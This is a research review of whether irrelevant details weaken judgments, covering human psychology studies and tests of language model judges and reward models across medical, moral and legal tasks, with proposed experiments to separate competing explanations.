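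*reWordBench* (2025) rewrites test items from RewardBench in ways that should preserve their meaning, or at least the ranking of the answers. One of its three families of edits targets code, mathematics and safety questions. The leading reward models on RewardBench all proved brittle, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes their drops in accuracy as large, even after minor edits.

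These drops in accuracy aren't enough to show dilution. Some of the rewrites are machine-made paraphrases whose meaning nobody has strictly verified. To measure dilution with reWordBench, a tester would select the edits that add neutral text to both answers and record the reward for each answer, not only the accuracy. The existing test would then provide all four scores for each question.

### Datasets that could become crossed tests

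Lukassen et al., Soumik, and Li et al. have released their data. The table shows what these datasets and two of the benchmarks above would need.

| Dataset | What it already has | What a tester would add |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBiasBench | The better answer without the feature and the worse one with it | The better answer with the feature and the worse one without it |
| Lukassen and colleagues' padding and citation tests | Both answers, each with and without the addition | Comparisons in which both answers have the addition |
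| RM-Bench | Correct and incorrect answers in three styles | Irrelevant detail in place of the fuller explanations |
| Soumik's length pairs | Short and long versions of equally good answers | A worse answer in both lengths |
| Li and colleagues' scoring data | Answers written to deserve each score from 1 to 5 | The same irrelevant detail in every answer |

Lukassen and colleagues' padding test requires the least new writing, but its two answers are both correct and differ mainly in clarity. Padding can make an answer less clear, so it is relevant to that difference. A tester would do better to use a bad answer from another of their tests, in which GPT-4-Turbo broke the better answer's reasoning, and ask the judge to rate only the reasoning.

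Li and colleagues' data may be the best starting point for testing judges that give scores. For questions that already had a reference answer worth 5, they used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to add answers worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model wrote each answer to fit the description of its score, and the other checked whether it did. The researchers included these answers in the judge's prompt as references, but a tester could have the judge grade them instead. The five levels of quality would show whether irrelevant detail narrows the whole range of scores or only lowers the top ones.

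Each of these datasets would still need details that have passed the irrelevance checks, and filler of the same length. The tester would also have to rescore the answers, because a file that records only which answer won doesn't show how far apart they were.

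## What tests on language models have found

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model judge for the dilution effect. Such an experiment would show the judge good and bad answers, with and without the same irrelevant detail, and check whether the detail brings their scores closer together. Reward models also seem not to have been tested this way, nor have language models acting as jurors or recruiters, though such a test could exist under another name. The effect in people is known in AI research. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what AI researchers can learn from social science, describes the experiment with 3 and 31 hours of study.

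In many related experiments, researchers have added irrelevant material to medical cases, moral choices and legal appeals, and recorded how the model's judgment changed. A shift toward the middle would suggest dilution. The added material could instead shift judgments in one direction regardless of the evidence, or make them less accurate with no pattern to the mistakes.

### Deciding whether a case is complete

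In October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues published the closest test so far. Each model read two short medical cases and chose the one with enough information for a decision. A case about an 80-year-old with heart failure is sufficient, because the patient already has the 2 points that mean high risk on the CHADS2 scale. Another case describes a patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and omits the patient's age and stroke history. It is insufficient because the total could be anything from 1 to 4.

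The researchers built 120 such pairs, eight for each of the 15 scoring systems. The two cases in a pair lacked the same number of facts and were about equally long, at 41 tokens on average. They then lengthened one case at a time by adding either irrelevant medical text, in one of three lengths, or one more relevant fact, such as the patient's age. No addition changed which case was sufficient.

They summarized the results with a measure called attraction:

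attraction = error rate with the text in the insufficient case − error rate with the text in the sufficient case

An error means choosing the insufficient case. A model that favors whichever case contains the added text makes more errors when the text is in the insufficient case and fewer when it is in the sufficient one, so its attraction is positive. A model that favors the case without the added text has a negative attraction. If the text only confuses the model, errors rise equally in both conditions and the attraction is zero.

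OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong on 34.2% of the original pairs when it answered without reasoning first. Adding about 8 tokens of irrelevant text, such as a sentence about the mother's osteoarthritis, raised the error rate to 47.5% when the text was added to the sufficient case and lowered it to 26.7% when it was added to the insufficient case. The attraction was therefore −20.8 percentage points. The table gives the attraction for all five models, in percentage points, without reasoning and at the highest reasoning level tested.

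| Model | 8 irrelevant tokens: without → with reasoning | 127 irrelevant tokens: without → with reasoning | One relevant fact: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −20.8 → 0 | −23.3 → 0 | +29.2 → +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −16.7 → −0.8 | −34.2 → −8.3 | +16.7 → +19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −35.8 → −10.0 | −68.3 → −0.8 | +26.7 → +19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −34.2 → +2.5 | −66.7 → 0 | +8.3 → +13.3 |
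| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −19.2 → −4.2 | −56.7 → −7.5 | +14.2 → +18.3 |

Without reasoning, all five models were less likely to choose a case when it contained irrelevant text, and longer text had a larger effect. Reasoning removed most of this effect. With full reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 2.5% of pairs whichever case contained the 8 tokens of irrelevant text. With so few errors, any remaining effect would be hard to detect, but the effect also shrank in the other models, which made more errors.

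The relevant facts had the opposite effect. Models tended to choose the case with the extra fact, even when the information in it was still insufficient, and reasoning did not correct this in most models. Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias, meaning that a model treats the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it.

Irrelevant text can affect a model's judgments even when the attraction is zero. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B was wrong on 16.7% of the original pairs and on 23.3% when either case contained 127 irrelevant tokens. The text seems to have made the model less accurate without shifting its choices in one direction, although eight extra errors in 120 pairs could be due to chance.

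### How this resembles dilution

In the sufficient case, the resemblance is close. A few words with no bearing on a patient's stroke risk made adequate evidence look inadequate.

Errors fell in the insufficient condition, which fits dilution less well. If irrelevant text pulled judgments of sufficiency toward the middle, it would have made an insufficient case look more complete, and errors would have risen. Instead, it pushed the models' judgments of sufficiency in one direction, toward "insufficient".

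Dilution could still affect the judgment behind that answer. If irrelevant text moves a model's estimate of the probability that the patient is at high risk toward 50%, the model would be less certain about cases containing that text and would avoid those cases, as these models did. In the theft story that Albertazzi and colleagues used, the people who went back to exactly 50% after an irrelevant clue might also have said they needed more evidence.

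However, the models may have avoided the more cluttered case because of the clutter itself. They may also have treated a note about the mother's joints as evidence that the doctor had failed to record what mattered. Length could also contribute. The models favored cases with an added relevant fact of the same length, but the information in that fact may have outweighed a tendency to avoid longer cases. Watanabe and colleagues treat the avoidance as an effect of context length, but they had no condition with unrelated filler to separate the effect of length from that of content.

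Asking the model for the probability that the patient is at high risk could largely settle whether the cause is dilution or a general dislike of clutter. In some sufficient cases the patient is certain to reach the threshold, and in others the patient is certain to fall short. Dilution would lower the estimates for patients certain to reach it and raise them for patients certain to fall short. There is no obvious reason why a general dislike of clutter would do both.

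Two features of the experiment may have made the effect unusually large. Without reasoning, the models were wrong on 34% to 43% of the original pairs, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their choices must have been easy to change. The experiment also used pairwise comparison, which the researchers chose partly because it amplifies superficial cues. They did not test models judging one case at a time.

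### A remark about the weather

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the model either waited for more information or submitted a final diagnosis after each medical fact. The benchmark has 1,050 cases, each with ten possible diagnoses and about 26 facts on average. Two copies of a case were identical except that, at the same point, one repeated a fact and the other included an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather.

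Across nine models, the next response differed between the two copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. The model either gave a different diagnosis in each copy, or gave a diagnosis in one and waited in the other. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, had the highest rate.

Neither addition contained any new medical information, so the models were sensitive to text that should not matter. But the comparison was between two altered copies, so it can't show which alteration caused the difference. The weather might have made a model's answers less definite, or the repeated fact might have made them more definite. The percentage also counts every kind of difference alike, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference.

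Some of these differences may reflect general instability and have little to do with irrelevant text. When Feng and colleagues changed only the letters assigned to the ten diagnoses, the final outcome changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases.

Feng and colleagues did collect the data for a better analysis, measuring the probability that the model assigned to each diagnosis immediately before and after the addition. With ten candidates, an even split gives each one 10%. After the remark about the weather, dilution would lower the probability of a leading diagnosis toward 10%, whether or not that diagnosis was correct, and raise the probability of an unlikely one.

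### Lower confidence after irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked two older OpenAI models to answer questions and state their confidence. Some questions came with no evidence, some with useful evidence and some with irrelevant evidence that belonged to a different question. By Bayes' rule, the irrelevant evidence should not have changed the models' confidence, but confidence was lower than with no evidence in five of the six comparisons. Each arrow in the table runs from confidence with no evidence to confidence with irrelevant evidence.

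| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Science | 85.1% → 71.4% | 67.0% → 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trivia | 82.7% → 69.0% | 84.6% → 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 74.0% → 76.5% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | Science | 92.5% → 86.1% | 73.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 91.5% → 87.8% | 94.0% → 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 92.4% → 89.0% | 24.0% → 19.5% |

This often partly resembles dilution, but the irrelevant text replaced the useful evidence instead of accompanying it. The model became less confident in what it had learned during training, so the experiment can't show whether irrelevant text weakens evidence in the prompt.

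The lower confidence was also partly justified. On science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence fell by 13.7 points and its accuracy by 14.0, so it remained about as overconfident as before. The drop was less justified for GPT-4o on trivia, where confidence fell by 3.7 points while accuracy hardly changed, though this effect is small and was measured on 200 questions.

Another condition in the same experiment is closer to the human design because it added sentences to the useful evidence. These sentences contradicted part of it. On science questions, adding them raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 94.3% to 94.5% and lowered GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 97.7%. Both models lost more confidence on mathematics, but never more than 5 points. It would therefore be surprising if an irrelevant remark in the same place had a large effect. The useful evidence often revealed the answer, though, so a test with weaker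 evidence might have a different result.

### One model that moved toward the middle

The best candidate for a pull toward the middle comes from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to test whether emotional stories affect moral choices. The models read a short story and then a scenario with two possible actions. The researchers included neutral stories as a comparison, such as one about someone untangling an elaborate hairdo after a party.

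In the clear-cut scenarios, one action was plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In the dilemmas, both actions broke some moral rule. When one action followed a rule and the other broke it, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would follow the rule. The table compares the average probabilities with no story and with a neutral story.

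| Model | Clear-cut scenarios | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% → 97.9% | 63.8% → 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% → 75.7% | 56.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% → 98.8% | 63.9% → 66.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% → 99.6% | 70.9% → 71.7% |

Only Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, moved substantially toward 50%. Its average fell from 96.2% to 75.7% in the clear-cut scenarios and from 56.1% to 52.3% in the dilemmas. In log odds, these averages lost roughly 65% and 63% of their distance from an even chance. A constant push toward breaking rules that was strong enough to cause the first drop would have lowered the dilemma average to about 14%.

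Either dilution or position bias could explain these numbers. Each number is an average over both orders of the two actions, so a stronger preference for whichever action came first would also have moved it toward 50%. Separate results for each order would show which explanation is right.

Llama's results on another task are evidence against dilution. The four models rated 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong, and dilution should have pulled ratings toward the middle, making "acceptable" more common. With neutral stories, Llama's average probability for that answer fell from 17.3% to 14.6%, and Qwen's fell from 80.6% to 74.0%. The changes for Gemma and GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant. The stories were in the system prompt this time, away from the action being rated, which may have changed their influence.

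The reverse of dilution also occurred. When Qwen3-4B judged 250 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, it was on average almost evenly divided between blaming the poster (48.5%) and blaming the other party (46.6%). Adding a neutral story changed these averages to 22.1% and 72.8%. If the story had only weakened the evidence in each post, the split would have stayed about even.

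### Emotional stories and labels

The effect of unpleasant stories had a clearer direction. In one such story, a drunk man with bad breath grabs the reader's sleeve outside a train station. In the clear-cut scenarios, Qwen3-4B's average probability of following the moral rule was 86.1% after unpleasant stories, compared with 98.8% after neutral ones. GPT-4.1's fell by less than a percentage point. Unpleasant stories also made three of the four models more likely than neutral stories did to call other people's actions wrong. Qwen3-4B's average probability of calling an action wrong was 11.9% without a story, 16.9% with a neutral one and 33.1% with an unpleasant one.

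Shaw and colleagues tried to exclude stories that could reasonably affect a moral judgment. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. The mood of the remaining stories still affected the models' judgments. A dilution test that used only unpleasant details would also pick up this effect, which is another reason to prefer dull details.

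Labels can also push a judge in one direction. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models compared two answers, one labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then compared them again with the labels swapped. On LitBench, a creative-writing dataset, GPT-4o chose the first answer 16 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. For a Gemini judge, the difference was 4 points. The judges also favored answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to a human, and ranked answers attributed to a language model or an unknown author lower still.

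Both answers had a label in every comparison. A judge that only gave quality less weight when labels were present would do so in both arrangements, and the difference between them would stay at zero. The measure can therefore detect whether labels push a judge toward an answer, but it can't detect dilution. The judges also never acknowledged the labels in their explanations, so anyone looking for dilution by reading a judge's reasons could easily miss it.

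Language models also take unrelated information into account when they recommend medical treatments, according to research led by Abinitha Gourabathina, a graduate student, and reported by MIT News. That finding alone doesn't establish dilution, which would make urgent cases seem less urgent and trivial ones more so. Irrelevant details could instead make every case seem less urgent. Gourabathina had earlier run experiments that swapped patients' gender, which would be a risky choice for a dilution test. Gender matters to the diagnosis of some conditions, so a tester would have to check case by case that it was irrelevant.

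### Sympathetic defendants

Legal experiments are especially relevant here because the law often specifies what a judge should ignore. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They independently varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Other researchers had earlier run the same experiment on 31 US federal judges.

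Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved similarly, but the federal judges did the opposite and were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o into acting more like the human judges, without success.

In a later experiment, AI models and human judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

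These results are good evidence against a large effect of sympathy, at least in the models and cases tested. They are weaker evidence against dilution, because every version of the war crimes case included a personal portrait of the defendant. If any portrait at all made precedent count for less, it could have done so in both the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions. A version with only the legal issues would provide the missing comparison. Dilution could also make a model less sure of its ruling without changing the ruling itself.

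Studies of simulated juries raise a similar difficulty. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The factors studied included the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) uses 500 invented criminal cases with statements of about 15 sentences, in which defendants appeal for sympathy, justify what they did or express remorse.

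To test for dilution, the defendant would need to say something neutral and irrelevant, like the details about Siem's taste in clothes that Madsen and colleagues gave their participants, and the jurors would need to see it in both strong and weak cases. Race and status don't meet this requirement because they can trigger prejudice. Nor does a plea for sympathy, which is meant to move the jury in one direction, or a justification, which may be legally relevant.

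*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* tested three OpenAI models on legal questions with dull filler sentences added, either in blocks of 10 or 30 around the question or scattered through it. The same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's, and the models' ranking changed. The results cover only whether each answer was right, so they can't show whether the filler weakened the effect of the evidence, favored certain answers or made the facts harder to find.

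### Pull, push or lost accuracy

The table sorts the results by the pattern they show. "Unclear" means that the reported result is compatible with more than one pattern.

| Study | Irrelevant material | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues, without reasoning | Medical history that doesn't affect the score | Push toward judging a case insufficient, possibly caused by a pull in the estimate of risk |
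| Watanabe and colleagues, with reasoning | The same text | Much weaker push, and none for GPT-5.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | A remark about the weather, compared with a repeated fact | Unclear: responses changed, but the direction is unknown |
| Kim and colleagues | Evidence for a different question | Mostly lower confidence, often with lower accuracy; no test of evidence in the prompt |
| Shaw and colleagues, neutral stories | An everyday event | Pull toward the middle for one small model on one task, with position bias as a rival explanation |
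| Shaw and colleagues, unpleasant stories | An unpleasant event | Push toward breaking rules and condemning others |
| *The Silent Judge* | Labels for date and author | Push toward newer answers and expert authors |
| MIT News | Nonclinical information | Unclear: recommendations changed |
| Posner and Saran | A sympathetic portrait of the defendant | No push found; dilution not tested |
| *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* | Filler sentences | Unclear: accuracy changed, sometimes in opposite directions for different models |

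## Working out the cause

Psychologists disagree about why irrelevant details make people's judgments less extreme. People may judge by resemblance, average evidence that they should add up, assume that everything they hear is relevant, or guess at evidence they haven't seen. These explanations imply different behavior in a language model judge, so experiments could tell them apart. A model might also show the effect for reasons that don't apply to people, such as how it divides its attention among tokens.

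### Resemblance

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley proposed that the dilution effect occurs because people predict whichever outcome the person they are judging most resembles. In the version Tetlock and Boettger describe, resemblance increases with each feature the person shares with the typical case and decreases with each one they don't.

For example, suppose each shared feature adds 2 points of resemblance and each unshared one subtracts half a point. A student who studies 3 hours a week shares one feature with the typical failing student and scores 2. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, which people don't associate with failing, the score drops to 1. The same details make a student who studies 31 hours a week seem less like the typical top student, so both predictions become more moderate.

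If this is right, the effect should depend on which details people read. Peters and Rothbart reported two experiments in which irrelevant details weakened a prediction, strengthened it or left it unchanged, depending on how typical the details were of the category. They concluded that Nisbett and colleagues had found dilution because the details they used made the student a worse fit for the category. In such experiments, however, a detail typical of lazy students, such as sleeping until noon, may be real evidence about grades.

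Resemblance explains Shanteau's bead experiment less convincingly. Adding two mixed pairs to two white beads makes four white beads out of six, or 67%, which is much closer to the 70% in the mostly white box than the original all-white sample was. If people had judged only by resemblance to that box, the mixed pairs should have made them more confident, but their confidence fell. However, the larger sample also looked more like the other box, so a rule that compared the two resemblances might still explain the result.

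### Averaging instead of adding

Shanteau explained the effect by proposing that people average evidence. Suppose one useful item is worth 9 and three irrelevant items are worth 5 each, on a scale where 5 is neutral. The useful item alone gives a judgment of 9, but the average of all four is (9 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 6. If people instead added the items' distances from 5, the total would be 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, the same as for the useful item alone. Bayes' rule is also additive, and irrelevant evidence adds zero to the log odds.

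Averaging also implies that adding weak supporting evidence can weaken the overall judgment. Adding an item worth 7 to one worth 9 lowers the average to 8, although the summed distance from neutral (5) rises from 4 to 6. This matches the face experiment by Hotaling and colleagues, in which the diluting half of the face was weak evidence for the right answer.

The bead results fit averaging fairly well, but they fit equally well with a rule in which each mixed pair removes the same share of the remaining distance from 50%. The average estimate was 19.3 percentage points above 50% after two white beads, 14.0 points above after one mixed pair was added, and 10.6 points above after two. Averaging reproduces the first drop if the original evidence counts about 2.6 times as much as a mixed pair, and it then predicts about 11 points after the second pair. The equal-share rule predicts about 10.

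The simplest averaging rule fails when extra evidence is as strong as the original, because two items worth 9 still average 9. Including a neutral starting impression in the average solves this. If that impression is worth 5, one item worth 9 gives a judgment of 7, and two give about 7.7.

People don't seem to average all the time. Hotaling and colleagues explained their results with a model that mixes averaging with optimal use of the evidence. They split the faces to make students combine the halves more deliberately, and this increased dilution. Averaging also can't explain why many participants given Albertazzi and colleagues' theft story went back to exactly 50%, since an average of neutral evidence and evidence of guilt should stay above 50%.

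### Assuming that everything is relevant

In ordinary conversation, people rarely mention irrelevant things. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as one of the rules listeners rely on to understand what a speaker means. A participant who learns that Robert plays tennis may therefore assume that the experimenter mentioned it for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raised this possibility in 1989, and Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger returned to it in 1996. On this view, dilution is a sensible response to an experimenter who mentions irrelevant details.

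Tetlock and Boettger also suggested that the effect should disappear when a detail is too absurd to connect with grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter, because people should stop trying to use it. They didn't test this, and they noted that such a remark would also make people doubt the speaker's sanity.

Igou and Bless tested the explanation in their product experiment. Madsen and colleagues report that half of the participants read beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, dilution did not occur when participants had reason to doubt that the usual rule applied. However, such a warning might help people discard irrelevant details whatever their reason for using them.

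Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalyzed these data and found weak support at best for the conversational explanation. A new experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis of the available studies found no support for it. In the experiment, only people with a high need for structure, a preference for clear and orderly situations, showed dilution. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original study and argued that explaining dilution by motivation had its own limits. Kemmelmeier rejected the objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007).

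Madsen and colleagues tried to weaken the conversational rule by having witnesses supply the facts instead of the experimenter, and still found dilution. But jurors can reasonably assume that a lawyer called each witness for a purpose. Thirty participants in the second experiment left comments after reading a reliable witness's report of the threats and an unreliable witness's description of Siem's clothes. Thirteen thought the testimony about clothes would change how a jury saw the case, and 11 thought it would make no difference. One of the 13 wrote that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantive to say.

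The theft story is better evidence that conversation isn't the whole explanation, because many participants reset their estimates after clues they knew were worthless.

### When an empty remark is informative

The comment about the prosecution's credibility suggests a case in which dilution is reasonable. If a speaker would have given any stronger evidence they had, a weak or empty remark suggests they had none.

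Suppose a prosecutor has strong evidence in 80% of cases where the defendant is guilty and 20% of cases where the defendant is innocent, and always uses it when it exists. If the prosecutor talks about the defendant's clothes instead, the likelihood ratio for guilt is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. A juror who put the chance of guilt at 50% should lower it to 20%. If a computer had picked the remark at random, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the juror should stay at 50%.

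In what psychologists call the weak evidence effect, evidence for a claim makes people believe it less. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes an example from research by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman. Participants estimated the chance that Republicans would win the US House of Representatives in 2010. Some first read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado, which is slight evidence in the party's favor.

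Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modeled a listener who considers why the speaker chose a piece of evidence:

P(truth | evidence shown) ∝ P(speaker shows this evidence | truth) × P(truth)

In the model, the speaker can show only true evidence and prefers evidence that would persuade a naive listener. The chance of showing an item is proportional to p^β, where p is the probability a naive listener would assign to the speaker's claim after seeing that item. The speaker picks at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the most persuasive item when β is very large.

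Barnett and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. One contestant can see all the sticks, may show the judge one, and wins if the judge says yes. Suppose the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If it was picked at random and all lengths are equally likely, the other four should average 5 inches, for an overall average of 5.2, which supports the claim. But if it is the longest stick, the others lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, for an overall average of 4.

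The 723 participants first said which stick from an example set they expected a contestant to show. They then saw one stick from a contestant who wanted the judge to say "longer" (or "shorter" in other versions) and rated the claim on a scale where 50 was neutral. A weakly supportive stick lowered the average rating to 34.7 among the 485 participants who had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, while the average among the other 238 was 50.1.

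The best-fitting β was 2.26, so a stick with twice another's p is about five times as likely to be shown. The model fitted the data only slightly better than one in which evidence counts against a claim whenever it falls below a minimum standard. Their scores on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, were −16.4 and −13.3, each with a standard error of more than 9. Participants also chose their own expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

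The weak evidence effect differs from dilution because it moves belief away from the speaker's position and can push it past the neutral point. It would look like dilution only if speakers on both sides added empty remarks. A prosecutor's remark about clothes would then lower the estimated chance of guilt, and a similar remark from the defense would raise it.

### Guessing at missing evidence

The irrelevant detail may not cause the error, because the people Sanborn and colleagues tested made mistakes mainly when they saw only the useful evidence.

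Suppose a task normally provides two clues, and a participant has seen only one, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The participant assumes that the missing clue would point the same way and gives it a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is 4.5, so the estimate rises from 50% to 82%. If the second clue then turns out to be neutral, the estimate falls to 75%, which is correct. The estimate falls because the neutral clue replaced a bad guess, though the fall looks like dilution.

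This kind of guessing explained Sanborn and colleagues' results better than the other hypotheses they considered. It applies most naturally when people expect a fixed number of clues. A description of a student could contain any number of facts, so it is less clear what participants would fill in. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why irrelevant clues in the theft story changed estimates more than messages saying there was no new information did.

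### Predictions for a language model judge

For each explanation, the table gives a prediction about a judge's behavior and a change to the test items that would help distinguish that explanation from the others.

| Explanation | Prediction | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Details typical of good answers dilute a good answer's score less than untypical ones, or raise it | Vary how typical the detail is, using only details that raters consider irrelevant |
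| Averaging | The spread shrinks as the number of irrelevant facts grows, and a weak but valid argument lowers a good answer's score | Divide the same number of tokens among one, three or six facts |
| Assumed relevance | Details dilute less if nobody chose them for their relevance | Say that a program drew the details at random |
| Strategic speaker | An empty remark moves the judgment against whoever made it | Attribute the same remark to a supporter, a critic or a random draw |
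| Missing evidence | A statement that nothing is missing shrinks the spread as much as an irrelevant detail | Add that statement to items with a known correct probability |

The note about a random draw needs careful wording. "A program picked the last sentence at random" singles out that sentence, so a judge may treat the note as an instruction to ignore it. A better version would use clues with stated probabilities and say that a program drew all of them at random, including the useful ones. Nothing would then suggest that anyone chose a clue for its relevance, but the judge would still need to use the useful clues.

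If dilution disappears under that note, the judge could have been assuming that every remark is relevant or reasoning about the speaker's strategy. Naming the speaker would help distinguish these explanations. In a criminal case, a judge that reasons about strategy should lower its estimate of the chance of guilt after an irrelevant remark from the prosecution and raise it after the same remark from the defense. A judge that only assumes relevance should move its estimate toward the middle whoever speaks.

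Answers to ordinary questions are different because their authors all want high scores. Padding might suggest that an author had nothing better to say, whether the answer was right or wrong. A judge that reasoned this way would have a directional bias, because it would lower the scores of both right and wrong answers.

Another comparison is to add an absurd detail, such as a remark about methane storms on Jupiter. If the judge averages everything in its input, the remark should count as one more neutral item. If the judge looks for a connection to the question, the remark should dilute less than a detail about tennis. The result would be hard to interpret if the judge also treated the remark as a sign that the answer's author was malfunctioning.

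Only some of these changes work for a reward model. An ordinary reward model cannot reliably use a note about where a sentence came from, but a tester can still vary how typical the details are and how many facts they contain. The need for structure that Kemmelmeier studied has no obvious counterpart in either kind of judge.

### Attention spread over more tokens

When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of the information they carry. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, so irrelevant text can leave less weight for the evidence. For example, if the evidence has a raw weight of 90 and each of 10 filler tokens has a raw weight of 1, the evidence gets 90 / 100, or 90%, of the attention. With 90 filler tokens, it gets 90 / 180, or 50%.

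This arithmetic resembles Shanteau's averaging rule, but the model's final judgment need not be an average. Each layer performs many of these calculations, and some can give filler almost no weight. Later layers can also amplify a signal that earlier ones weakened.

If spread-out attention caused dilution, the number of added tokens should matter more than the number of facts they contain, and plain filler should do about as much damage as irrelevant details about the subject. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 datasets covering other tasks, including reasoning, tool use and answering questions from documents, and found that the content of the added text mattered a great deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without added text, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question.

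Accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning as the added text became more similar to the question, but making the added text longer did not lengthen the outputs. Lee and colleagues infer that the models mistook similar text for useful information. This explanation is closer to assumed relevance than to attention being spread too thinly, and resembles how participants searched for a meaning in Robert's tennis.

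Lee and colleagues also measured attention directly in one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, as it answered simple arithmetic questions with irrelevant numbers added. At the start of one question, you have a cat and a dog, and there is a 46% probability that they have certain weights. The model's attention to the irrelevant text was much higher when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

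This correlation doesn't show that attention caused the errors. A model that is already failing to solve a problem might attend to more of the text, and a model might also attend to a distractor in order to reject it. In another test, the models became less certain about which tokens to write as the number of misleading passages rose from zero to ten. A model can become less certain about its wording without moving its judgment toward the middle, so this result doesn't establish dilution. The models were also solving problems, not scoring good and bad answers, so none of these results shows whether irrelevant text reduces the spread of a judge's scores.

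To test the attention explanation, a researcher could reduce a judge's attention to the irrelevant detail and check whether the original spread returns. The researcher should also reduce attention to plain filler for comparison, because interfering with attention can itself lower accuracy, as Liu's tests with hidden text showed.

### Learned links between filler and quality

A judge may also have learned from its training data how filler relates to quality. If people usually rejected answers with unrequested background, a reward model could learn to subtract points for it. This would be a directional bias, since good and bad answers would lose the same amount.

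Dilution could arise if filler made the preference labels less reliable. Suppose people chose the correct answer in 90% of pairs without filler, but only 75% of pairs with it, perhaps because they skimmed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of about 2.2 for the plain pairs and 1.1 for the padded ones. A reward model that learned both differences would reproduce the labels accurately, including their mistakes, and would have a dilution index of 0.5.

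A researcher could test whether less accurate labels cause dilution by training two copies of a reward model on the same pairs, half of them padded. The first copy would get labels that are equally accurate with and without filler, while the second would get less accurate labels for the padded pairs. If only the second copy showed dilution on new questions, the labels would be the cause. If both showed it to the same degree, the cause would have to be something else, such as the model's architecture or earlier training.

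### Steering a judge's scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant cues affect judges internally. They first measured how seven kinds of cue, including citations, claims about the author and reviewers' opinions, changed seven judges' scores on a 1-to-10 scale. Unfavorable cues lowered the average score by an amount that ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favorable cues had much less effect overall.

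Some favorable cues lowered scores. Adding a note that 92% of reviewers had found an answer helpful reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average score by about 0.46 points. The weak evidence effect could explain this, since an answer that needs an endorsement may seem suspect. But the judge could instead have penalized the inserted note itself, and the study didn't test which explanation was right.

Xu and colleagues then examined three of the judges whose activations they could read: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each answer, they compared the activations at the end of the prompt with and without a cue. Each type of cue tended to shift the activations in a characteristic direction.

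To test whether these directions could affect scores, the researchers used steering, which means changing the activations directly, on three kinds of unfavorable cue. Adding a cue's direction while the judge processed an answer without the cue produced scores like those the cue had caused. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought scores back close to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. A direction from a different kind of cue had more effect than a random one, but less than half as much as the matching direction.

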